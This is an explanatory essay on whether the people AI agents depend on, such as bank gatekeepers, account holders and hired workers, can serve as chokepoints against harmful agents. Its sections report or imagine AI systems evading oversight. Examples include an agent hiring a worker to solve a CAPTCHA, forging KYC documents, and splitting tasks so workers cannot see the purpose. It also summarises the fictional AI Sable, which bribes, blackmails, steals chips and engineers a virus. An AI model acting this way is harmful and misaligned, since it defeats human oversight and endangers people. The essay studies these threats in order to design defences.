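# Human intermediaries as chokepoints for AI actions in the physical and financial world

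## Where AI agents depend on people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a place, searches for rooms, stays within the budget, buys the flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes to a digital wallet. A chatbot given the same request would only offer suggestions.

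AI agents can now do long stretches of such work alone, but at many points they still depend on a human intermediary, a person whose act, identity or approval they need to get something done. Some of these points are also chokepoints, steps that many actions must pass through and where someone can see, slow or stop them. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an essay on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton takes this idea from work on international politics by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few nodes, such as banks and cloud providers. Whoever controls such a node can watch what flows through it and cut off that flow.

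Human intermediaries and chokepoints overlap only partly. A neighbour who carries one parcel for an agent is an intermediary, but nobody could supervise AI by watching neighbours. A card network that automatically blocks suspicious payments is a chokepoint that involves no human intermediary. The dispute is about human intermediaries who are also chokepoints. Some people regard them as a real safeguard against agents that go wrong or serve harmful purposes. Others expect that safeguard to fail. A third group would drop the requirement for a person, provided that every agent has an owner whom the authorities can trace.

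### Gatekeepers, account holders and hired workers

Human intermediaries play three roles. A gatekeeper checks or approves an action, such as a bank employee who reviews a new customer's documents or an agent's own user who must click "confirm" before a payment goes through. An account holder lends a legal identity, such as the name on a lease or the tax number on a form. A hired worker does physical or online work. For example, Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer because supplies were low.

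Most AI agents today act in someone else's name. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency, describes them as account-level proxies. Once a user authorises it, an agent can read messages, compare offers, fill in forms and run whole workflows inside the user's account. Its authority derives from the account holder, and if they withdraw permission, the agent has no right of its own to keep using the account.

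People in these roles also fail in different ways. A gatekeeper can get tired and approve actions that needed closer review. An account holder may lend their name to an account and never check how it is used. A hired worker can do a task in good faith without knowing its purpose.

### A pop-up shop, step by step

In a hypothetical, lawful example, a potter in Delaware asks an agent to open a pop-up shop for the three weeks before Christmas, with a small website for online orders. The agent can compare vacant units, write to landlords, price the mugs and design the site. It needs a person at six steps. The reason may be technical (software cannot do the step), commercial (a firm does not allow software to do it) or legal (only a person or a company may do it).

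An agent needs an email address so that landlords and suppliers can write to it. Mail providers commonly ask new users for a phone number and agreement to their terms, and the potter supplies both. This dependence has little to do with the agent's skill. The startup Andon Labs, which opens real shops with AI managers as experiments, gave the agent running its San Francisco store a phone number, an email account and a corporate credit card, according to the trade site Blooloop.

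A packaging supplier's sign-up page has a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out every square of a photograph that contains a traffic light. If the agent fails, the potter or a paid online helper solves it. The agent needs this help only until software can solve the puzzle. Even then, the supplier's terms may bar automated visitors, and solving the puzzle does not give the agent permission.

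The potter wants to register a company to keep the shop's debts separate from the household's. If it is a corporation, the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section requires at least one director, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The law is less clear for other kinds of company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), an AI founder and Delaware's Secretary of State, recall a 2023 argument that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by software. Federal tax rules close much of this gap. To get a federal tax number, a business must name a responsible party who owns or controls it. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* guidance requires this to be "a person, not an entity", with an exception only for government bodies. A stand-in with little or no control over the assets cannot apply.

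*A bank account.* Banks and some other firms must establish who a customer is before serving them, a duty known as KYC, or know your customer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, an American bank must normally collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The customer can be a company, which may prove its existence with papers such as articles of incorporation, so the rule by itself does not require a human being. But an American company's identification number is a taxpayer number, and the tax form used to get one requires the company to name a human as its responsible party.

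The website needs a server. A hosting firm wants a customer it can bill, reach and, if necessary, cut off, so the potter provides a card and working contact details. An agent can readily handle the rental. In tests from April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* found that models were already good at navigating hosting firms' websites and choosing a server of the right size.

The potter's shop would need an assistant to collect the keys, unpack the mugs and do other physical work. In Andon Labs' San Francisco store, attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports. Andon Labs also signed the lease. The potter's shop would likewise need a legal person to employ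 its assistant.

| Step | Who the person is | What the person supplies | Kind of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | The potter, as account holder | A phone number and agreement to the terms | Commercial |
| CAPTCHA | The potter or an online helper, as hired worker | A solved puzzle | Technical; also commercial if the site bars software |
| Registered business | The potter, as account holder | A name, a tax number and, for a corporation, a human director | Legal |
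| Bank account | The potter, as account holder; bank staff, as gatekeepers | Identity details; a decision to accept them | Legal; also commercial if the bank wants more than the rule does |
| Rented server | The potter, as account holder | A payment card and a working contact | Commercial |
| Keys and shelves | A shop assistant, as hired worker; the potter, as account holder | Physical work; a signature on the lease and the job contract | Technical for the work, legal for the contracts |

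### What better software changes

Progress in AI removes only one of the three kinds of need, the technical one. A model that reads distorted images perfectly no longer needs a person to solve CAPTCHAs, but it is no closer to being a company director, because lack of skill was never the reason AI systems were barred from that role.

A commercial need for a human ends when a firm changes its policy, which can happen quickly. The Miami Herald's account of Meow, a San Francisco startup, notes that banks had long wanted a human signature. In April 2026, Meow began to let agents open business accounts and move money. By late May, it was advertising in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that an agent could form a company and open its account in a single conversation. Archetype, an investment fund, likely has a commercial interest in such products, but its *Meow Lets AI Agents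 Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) shows that the process still required a person. The agent worked through the sign-up by itself until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off.

Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it arranged the electricity and internet contracts and the food permit, according to Daily Sabah. Mona also obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website, which did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification, according to the Andon Labs account quoted in Willison (2026). The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The missing identity check mattered more than Mona's ability, since even a highly capable agent would have had no honest way to pass one.

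Skill matters more when an agent is willing to cheat to get around a legal requirement. The AI Security Institute tested whether models could get past a simple simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check with fabricated documents. Every model failed, mostly because the forgeries were crude, and the institute concluded that agents would face significant barriers in traditional finance "without human enablers". It also expected results to improve substantially as image generators did. Better forgeries would make the legal requirement easier to break even if the law stayed the same, so in practice agents' legal need for people is only as strong as the checks that enforce it.

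Identity checks suit AI agents poorly. People prove who they are by something they are (a face or fingerprint), something they have (a phone) or something they know (a password), all tied to one lasting body that is hard to copy. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, points out that an agent has no such body. It has no face or fingerprint to check, and two copies of it can hold the same password.

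### Why an agent cannot own the shop

Current law treats an AI agent as a thing that people use. Owning property or making a contract requires legal personality, which AI systems do not have in English law. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly including the ability to do both of these things and to sue and be sued in one's own name. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) starts from the same premise, that these systems generate conduct that looks intentional, "yet they are not legal persons".

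If the agent clicks "accept" on the landlord's terms, the click may well create a binding lease, but the tenant is whoever authorised the agent. If the shop's roof then leaks on the mugs, somebody has to be able to demand compensation, and the agent has suffered no loss because the mugs were never its property. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord needs a party with assets, and whatever money the agent has been spending belongs to the potter or the potter's company. Likewise, an agent that controls a digital wallet can move the contents, but a court will still look for a person or company that owns them.

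These limits could change, because legal systems decide what counts as a legal person. They have given legal personality to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, and legislators could extend it again. A bill before Argentina's Congress would create companies run by AI agents, although The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) found that it keeps a human legal representative. For now, an agent can come closest to independence by running nearly everything inside a conventional company, but people must still set up the company and take legal responsibility for it.

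### Two threats that need different defences

Worries about agents at these chokepoints mix two situations, one in which an agent acts against its owner's wishes and one in which it obeys a person who uses it to do harm. Denton names both in a single sentence, citing misaligned agents that make transactions beyond a user's authority and adversaries who exploit loosely governed agent wallets. But a check that works against misaligned agents can be useless against adversaries.

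If the potter's agent went astray and tried to open a secret second bank account, it would need a new account holder, and the potter is not willing. KYC is a real obstacle here, but it does not stop the agent from misusing an account it already has. Denton's example is a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, even though its safety guardrails should have made it ask for confirmation first. An identity check would not have caught that purchase, since the account and the customer were both genuine, but a gatekeeper at the moment of payment would have. The extreme version of this threat is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. Such a system has no willing owner, so every row of the table is an obstacle to it.

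Now suppose the potter is a fraudster who plans to take Christmas orders for mugs that do not exist. The account holder is now a willing participant from the start. The company and passport are real, so the bank has every reason to open the account. KYC mostly gives the police a trail to follow afterwards, which deters people who expect an investigation. Gatekeepers who notice odd payments can still help stop the fraud, as can hired workers who refuse a suspicious job. Recruiting accomplices used to be slow and risky because it relied on dark-web forums and personal contacts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that marketplaces such as RentAHuman, where software can hire people directly, remove much of that delay and risk.

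Some cases fit neither description well. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who taps "yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. The user wanted faster internet, and no agent rebelled. The paper argues that the law must at least be able to tie each AI action to a human principal, and compares this to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The FBI could then identify whose agent chose the route, but not whether its owner could have known.

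### What the disagreement turns on

How much protection these people provide depends partly on whether software can pass the check without them. If it can solve the puzzle or forge the document, the check stops only weaker agents. It also depends on whether an agent can hire or deceive the person it needs. In 2023, as Denton mentions, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. Using a worker who asks no questions takes an agent only a little time and money, so it is hard to call such a worker a safeguard.

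Legislators could require a person at some of these steps long after the technical and commercial reasons for one have gone. People who trust the chokepoints expect such a rule to keep somebody accountable. Doubters expect people to sign without reading and anyone who means harm to ignore the rule. Those who favour traceable agents would make the agent's owner responsible and let the software complete the steps itself.

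## The case that human chokepoints are a real safeguard

People who trust human chokepoints argue that an AI agent attempting anything large must deal repeatedly with banks, suppliers, employers and officials, and that each dealing gives someone a chance to notice a problem and stop it, so not every check has to work. Their case rests partly on institutions, especially those that move money, and partly on workers, because large harms have usually required many people, who can refuse to take part.

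### Money as a control point

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, made the institutional argument in a 2025 post. The post gives Denton's personal view, not the Bank's.

An AI agent may have no single off-switch, since it can run in the cloud across several services and countries. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore start earlier, with the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Chips are convenient to regulate because only a few firms make them, and officials can detect them, count them and deny them to a buyer. But a finished model can still become much more capable with little extra computing power, for instance when someone gives it better prompts or a web browser. Control over chips does little to limit such gains, which the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling".

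Denton thinks access to money may be one of the most important of these later gains. An agent that can pay can hire people for tasks it cannot do, rent computers to run more copies of itself, or buy advertising. Money also shares the properties that make chips easy to regulate. It is quantifiable, so a regulator can set a limit in pounds or dollars. It is concentrated, because most payments pass through fairly few banks, card networks and processors. It is detectable, because those firms keep records, and excludable, because they can turn a customer away.

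Denton draws on Farrell and Newman, who describe two powers that come with a central node. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see into every cell, is the power to watch, and the chokepoint effect is the power to cut somebody off. A government can have both powers without owning the network if it has legal authority over the firms at the centre. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has been used for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European Union sanctions, which made trade harder for Iran but did not stop it.

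"Enforcement need not be perfect", Denton writes, so long as enough activity runs through central firms to make unwanted conduct slow and expensive. The law already requires banks, card networks and exchanges to monitor and restrict illegal financial flows, and Denton would adapt those controls to AI agents. If agents come to rely on Visa, SWIFT or the payment processor Stripe, cutting off their access could serve as a "kill switch".

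The switch would also work in both directions, which Denton calls "reversible unhobbling". A payment firm can open an account with a low limit, raise the limit if all goes well and close the account if it does not, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can never recall them. Denton imagines a two-tier system in which people keep their present freedom over their money while agents work within a fenced-off part of it, subject to measures such as wallet registration and spending caps. If the fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated, governments can relax the rules. Denton leaves open who would hold these powers, but suggests a central bank for emergencies that threaten financial stability and consumer regulators for registration, or else a new authority.

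Much of this system is automatic, but it depends on human intermediaries. Identity checks tie each account to an identified holder, and a member of staff may have to decide what to do about a flagged payment.

A bank can detect a payment, though, without detecting that an agent made it, because most agents today act through their owner's account. A kill switch aimed at the agent would then cut off the owner too, and a bank that cannot tell the two apart has no obvious moment to use it. Registration would help much less with owners who have something to hide than with honest ones.

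### If agents stop using banks

Denton's argument is weakest where it assumes that economic activity will stay on regulated networks, because an agent can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without using a bank or giving a name. Denton replies, first, that most economic activity that matters, such as buying supplies and hiring workers, still depends on the regulated system. Second, agents that use cryptocurrency still need on-ramps and off-ramps, the services that exchange ordinary money for digital tokens and back, and regulators can watch those. Third, even decentralised networks tend to develop large nodes. Denton expects exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar) to become chokepoints over time.

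The first reply is qualified by "at least at present" and includes no figures. It was a reasonable description of 2025, but it depends on suppliers' habits, which can change.

The second reply works only as long as agents have to convert their tokens into ordinary money. Suppose an agent earns tokens from a customer and spends them with a hosting firm that accepts them. Neither payment goes through a ramp. The hosting firm may later exchange the tokens for dollars to pay its electricity bill, but the exchange will then check the identity of the firm, which is legitimate, rather than that of the agent. The more often tokens change hands before anyone cashes them in, the less a check at the ramp reveals about the agent.

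An issuer that can freeze its own tokens has a chokepoint wherever those tokens go, so I would expect the third reply to remain valid longest if the issuer always knew which wallet to freeze. But it has little information to identify the right wallet when no name is attached.

Strict controls may also undermine themselves. If banks made it hard for every agent to use their services, owners with lawful purposes would have a reason to move to tokens, and the banks would lose sight of their activity. Heavy use of the chokepoint effect therefore weakens the panopticon effect. This favors light limits that most owners will tolerate, which fits well with Denton's idea of adjustable access.

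Denton's case would be much weaker if there were evidence that agents can earn money, rent servers and pay workers for months without any regulated firm identifying a person behind them. A large total for stablecoin payments would not be enough, since much of that money may move between firms that do check their customers. Denton's case would be stronger if there were examples of a payment firm noticing a stray agent before its owner did, and stopping it.

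### Institutions that change slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect that better AI would not quickly remove any checks that work today. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. New methods have to become products, people have to decide to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits the pace of change, so a sudden improvement in models does not produce an equally sudden change in the world.

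Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and that they should. An AI system cannot remove such a limit by improving its own design. Delaware's requirement that company directors be human is one example. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor name malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as overlapping guardrails against doctors' reckless use of chatbots. They also mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

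Some limits are physical as well as institutional. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a clinical trial still takes years, partly because researchers have to wait to see how the drug affects patients' bodies.

This slowness provides less safety than it may seem to, because the limits mostly bind people who obey them. A fraudster can use an agent without the regulatory approval that a hospital waits for before it lets software make decisions. The argument gives good reason to think that lawful institutions will keep people at many checkpoints for years, but it does not show that those people will catch a harmful agent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately, on safety, that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving those systems the right values, and they say that a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting this one.

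The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The startup Meow's decision to let agents open bank accounts slightly supports this criticism, though a person still had to sign off the documents. The commercial habit of having people open accounts changed within months while the identity check remained, roughly as one would expect if legal limits are the durable ones.

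The authors' position has developed mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. Their original essay barely discussed it. In the 2025 guide, they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks are external, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

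By September 2026, Anthropic had estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan responded that even if all well-defined tasks were automated, people would still have the essential but hard-to-specify work between them, and called this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". On this view, people need not take part in every task, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points and developers invest in helping them understand it. Fully automated self-improvement could undermine that oversight, and Narayanan considers it a better target for regulation than the computing power a developer uses.

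That exception is important because it makes the safeguard depend on people staying involved in the AI companies' own research, where no bank or licensing board acts as a check.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) warn against defending every bottleneck. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace, regard institutions as a source of stability, and accept that slowing down can buy valuable time. But they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By that standard, a required human signature is worth keeping only if the signer adds something.

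The "normal technology" argument would be a weaker defence of chokepoints if heavily regulated fields such as medicine and banking, and not just a few startups, rapidly dropped human checks. It would also be weaker if AI research ran from start to finish without people. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether such research is possible. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents had written, but the group also reports rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

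### Harms that need many hands

Narayanan's points of oversight help only if the people there can say no. One encouraging example is from August 1991, when Soviet hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of dependence. It suggests that elections are the visible way citizens influence a state, but that the state's need for them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army may matter even more. Even a totalitarian government needs people for its security forces, so it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits, and the recruits may refuse particular orders. The paper compares this with "rentier states", which live on income such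 as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they have less need to listen to them.

Workers can also strike, or avoid an industry they consider harmful, and employers then have to pay more or do without them. If employers can fill the same jobs with AI systems, they can ignore those workers' objections.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the idea to a sudden seizure of power. A leader who wants to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems loyal only to the leader did their work instead, the leader would need hardly anyone. The report also considers AI systems that a developer has secretly made loyal to itself, and a small group with exclusive access to very powerful AI. It recommends setting rules against such misuse, auditing systems for hidden loyalties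 and giving more than one party access to the strongest systems.

A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter, and it applies to an agent's hired workers as much as to soldiers. Suppose a harmful project needs *n* people, and each of them independently has a probability *p* of recognising the harm and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance *p* that any one helper reports a project is 5%, a project with one helper goes unreported 95% of the time, one with 20 helpers 36% of the time, and one with 100 helpers less than 1% of the time. If software that never reports anything replaces 95 of those 100 people, the chance of going unreported rises to 77%, even though the five who remain are as likely to report as before. The numbers are invented, and real people influence one another, but the direction of the effect does not depend on these details.

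Reporting a job matters more than refusing it. If a worker just refuses, whoever is behind the project can offer the job to someone else with an hour's delay. Refusal alone stops a project only when replacements are scarce, as they were for the plotters in Moscow.

Both works conclude that replacing human workers removes this check. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any plot by AI systems. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. A government may prefer AI officials it can control, because they do not take bribes or "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Each replacement can look sensible to the people making it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, so a long stall would leave more of the check in place.

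Developers could try to restore some of the safeguard that human intermediaries provide by training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. This might work well against an ordinary criminal, but it offers less protection against the developers themselves, who decide what the systems will refuse.

### Whether people can see what they are part of

That arithmetic depends on *p*, which in turn depends on how much of the project each person can see. If every helper handles a harmless-looking fragment and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising the harm, even a project with 100 helpers goes unreported about 90% of the time.

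Large numbers of people can work on a project without knowing its purpose. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them learned what they had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima, so they had no chance to refuse to help build the bomb.

An agent could divide work even more finely by hiring strangers for one errand each. The members of the Alpha unit knew what storming a parliament meant, but someone who collects a parcel from a locker has no such understanding of what the errand is for. The argument from human cooperation is therefore strong for open coercion, where people can recognize the harm from the order itself, and weak for small paid jobs.

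Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, that limit offers little protection when an AI hires people for errands. A worker who earns $40 for carrying a parcel is acting in their own interest as far as they can tell, so nobody has to persuade them of anything unusual.

Central firms can often see patterns that individual workers can't. A bank can compare payments across many accounts, and a hiring platform can look at every job that one customer has posted. Three workers who separately handle a parcel, a rented van and a storage unit might see nothing unusual, but the platform that matched them might recognize a pattern. This broader view is the best reason to take Denton's argument and the argument from cooperation together. But someone at the firm has to look for such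 patterns and be willing to lose the customer.

Even people who can see the whole plan do not always refuse to take part. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and even genocide, and many of those people knew what they were doing. They claim only that systems which relied on people left those people some influence, and that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This limits the very worst outcomes over a long period, but it does not help the victims in the meantime. In a case with much lower stakes, a software maintainer refused an agent's code, but the maintainer could inspect the entire request before deciding.

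Experiments could test whether human chokepoints work. If agents could split an obviously harmful project into ordinary jobs, and workers completed them without asking questions or reporting them, hired workers would provide little protection. If platforms that could see all the jobs also missed the pattern, the case for gatekeepers would be weaker too. The case would be stronger if workers often asked what a job was for and platforms followed up on their reports.

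The number of people still in a position to object is easier to track than their willingness to do so. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. If both figures rise, human intermediaries are becoming a weaker check, however willing the remaining people are to object.

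## The case that human chokepoints will not hold

People who expect human chokepoints to fail argue that at many steps of a harmful project, an agent needs only one person to agree, no matter how many others refuse. The argument from cooperation focuses instead on how many people might object.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold an extreme version of this view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, which Soares defines as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task (Mounk's podcast interview, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). They expect people to lose control of such a system by default (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), and Soares thinks the most likely result is that everybody dies. Much of what they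 write about human helpers also applies to weaker agents, and researchers have a better chance of checking it there.

### How an AI without a body could act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. One entry explains how software could affect the physical world. In its example, the AI gets onto the internet, orders biological material from a commercial supplier, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to carry out a laboratory step. This starts a chain of events that ends in human extinction.

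Another entry distinguishes paying people from treating them as "manipulable machinery". An AI needs money and a job that the person will accept to pay someone, but only two-way contact to manipulate them. The danger therefore extends to gatekeepers, including the AI's operators, who are supposed to stop it and whom Yudkowsky calls "fallible, breakable, and manipulable".

*Memetic Judo #2*, a list of ways an AI might gain power, argues that an AI would not need a body to change the world, just as a human dictator does not need to be able to invade a country alone. The comparison also supports the case for human chokepoints, because a dictator's plans can collapse when soldiers refuse an order. But an AI's helpers, unlike most soldiers, may not know whose orders they are following.

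In a present-day example from Soares, some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, came to see themselves as living in symbiosis with their chatbot. They pass coded messages to one another on small internet forums, often at the chatbot's request. This shows that an AI with no special talent for manipulation can find followers, but not that they would do something dangerous or difficult. Soares admits that the messages seem to make little sense.

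*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a longer story about a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, copies of Sable befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies and earn money as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video for job interviews. They also bribe researchers and get a human intermediary to help place robots in a remote barn. Sable can complete other steps without a willing helper. It gets the use of 2,000 advanced chips through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity.

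Sable still depends on people long after it has escaped their control. It needs human workers to maintain its data centres, so when it secretly creates a deadly virus, it aims for one that lets it choose whom to save. Robots then take over the jobs of people who die. The book uses this story to answer the argument from cooperation, arguing that workers have no power over an AI that needs them if they do not know what they are working for.

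In Collier's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says that fully independent AI systems would have to run the mines, factories and power plants that support them, and keep expanding, even if a plague had killed every human. Recruiting one courier is far easier, so human chokepoints could stop working many years before AI stopped needing human labour.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of the story as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where a human can be sure of losing but can't predict a single move.

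Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a sceptical essay on AI risk, criticises writers for often asserting, without much detail, that an AI would defeat humanity. The Sable story is more concrete, but a list of possible routes does not show how likely each one is to work. The chess comparison does not show this either, since confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games, and no such record exists for an AI working against banks, employers and police. A review of the book in Lawfare lists three questions that it leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

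A milder version of the view does not require superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Their numbers would be alarming even if none of them was a genius. The behaviour of ordinary people matters more in this version, because the AI systems could not rely on superhuman persuasion.

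### Four premises and their weak points

The simplest premise is that *an agent needs only one willing person in many*. Soares observes that "there are a lot of humans who will do things for money", and an agent can ignore everyone who says no. But each refusal carries some risk for the agent, because the person who refused can tell others about the request. *Liberty by Design*, which considers what happens when institutions automate their work, notes that a whistleblower can alert the public even when colleagues comply.

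The willing person must also be able to carry out the request. Almost anyone can carry a parcel, but perhaps only three employees at a bank can release a particular blocked payment. If 5% of people would agree to an improper request, an agent that asks 50 couriers will probably find one who accepts. If it can ask only those three employees, its chance of finding one who accepts is 14%. The premise is therefore much stronger for hired workers than for gatekeepers.

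*An agent can divide a task so that no worker sees its purpose.* Krook (2026) warns in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that hired workers may not know they are taking part in a crime. But dividing a task makes it more likely to fail, because every extra worker adds a handover, at which a parcel can arrive late or a stranger can disappear with the money. Some tasks also look suspicious however finely an agent divides them, such as opening a bank account for a stranger and handing over the password.

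*Software can make many requests quickly.* A human criminal might need days to recruit one accomplice, whereas an agent can write to thousands of people in an afternoon and adapt each message to its reader. In the book, the public version of Sable can keep a file on every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate them. A less capable agent, though, is easier to detect when it sends so many messages. Email providers and hiring platforms can look for a burst of similar requests, and the agent needs accounts to send them from. If it writes slowly to avoid attention, it loses much of its advantage.

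*An agent can earn money online.* Soares thinks there are many ways to do this. The chatbot Truth Terminal, which became known as the first AI agent millionaire after a joke cryptocurrency named GOAT boomed, does not clearly show this. *So this went viral yesterday* attributes the $300,000 in its wallet at the time to people who had sent it tokens for free. Somebody else had created the coin, and the bot "didn't plan or manipulate anyone".

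A person also still stood between the bot and its fortune. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of the First AI Agent Millionaire* describes its creator, Ayrey, as a proxy who acted on its behalf after consulting it. The case is poor evidence that agents can run a profitable business, but it does suggest that an agent could acquire funds without much commercial skill, and a courier will accept money from a gift as readily as money from a sale. An agent with no cooperative creator would still have to find a way to spend the money.

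### A model of agreement and reporting

A simple model shows how much depends on the people who report a request. Suppose an agent needs help from one person, and each person it asks agrees with probability *p*. If nobody ever reports it, the chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, the agent has about a 92% chance of finding someone willing, even though 95% of people would refuse.

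Now suppose that each person may also report the request, with probability *r*, and that a report ends the attempt. Everyone else ignores the message. The agent succeeds at the first request with probability *p*. It succeeds at the second if the first person ignored it and the second agrees, which has probability (1 − *p* − *r*)*p*, and so on. If the agent can keep asking for as long as it likes, these probabilities add up to

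*p* / (*p* + *r*)

If a person ignores the request, the agent can ask someone else, so its success depends only on whether someone agrees before anyone reports it. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing (*p* = 0.05) and a 2% chance of reporting the request (*r* = 0.02), the agent succeeds about 71% of the time. On average, it takes about 14 requests before someone does either.

A large project usually needs more than one helper. If it has four such steps in a row, all with the same probabilities, the agent's chance of completing all four falls to about 26%. If *r* rises to 0.04, that chance falls to about 10%, although 91 people out of 100 still ignore the message.

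| Situation | Chance of success at one step | Chance of success at four steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% agree, nobody reports, 50 requests per step | 92% | 73% |
| 5% agree, 2% report | 71% | 26% |
| 5% agree, 4% report | 56% | 10% |
| 50% agree, 0.1% report | 99.8% | 99% |

In the last row, the agent has divided the task into harmless-looking errands. Half the people accept because the job seems ordinary, and hardly anyone sees a reason to report it. Four steps then offer almost no more protection than one. Adding steps helps only if the people involved can recognise that something is wrong.

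These numbers are illustrative, and the model rests on four disputable assumptions: people act independently, the agent can make unlimited requests, a report stops the agent, and the agent has no way around a step. Supporters of chokepoints mainly dispute independence and unlimited requests, while people who expect chokepoints to fail dispute the other two.

Chokepoints can be stronger when people's decisions are not independent. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of agreeing to a request, an agent that asks them all has a 92% chance of success. But if 5% of requests are acceptable to everybody and the rest to nobody, the average person still agrees 5% of the time, and asking all 50 people succeeds only 5% of the time. Banks and platforms can also make decisions less independent by warning all their staff after one suspicious approach. However, an agent can learn from refusals,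 so its later messages may be better.

A platform's limit on requests can help the defence even more. With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.02, letting the agent approach only five people at each step cuts its chance of getting through one step from 71% to about 22%, and its chance of getting through all four from 26% to about 0.2%. But the platform has to recognise that the requests come from the same agent, which is difficult if the agent can open new accounts.

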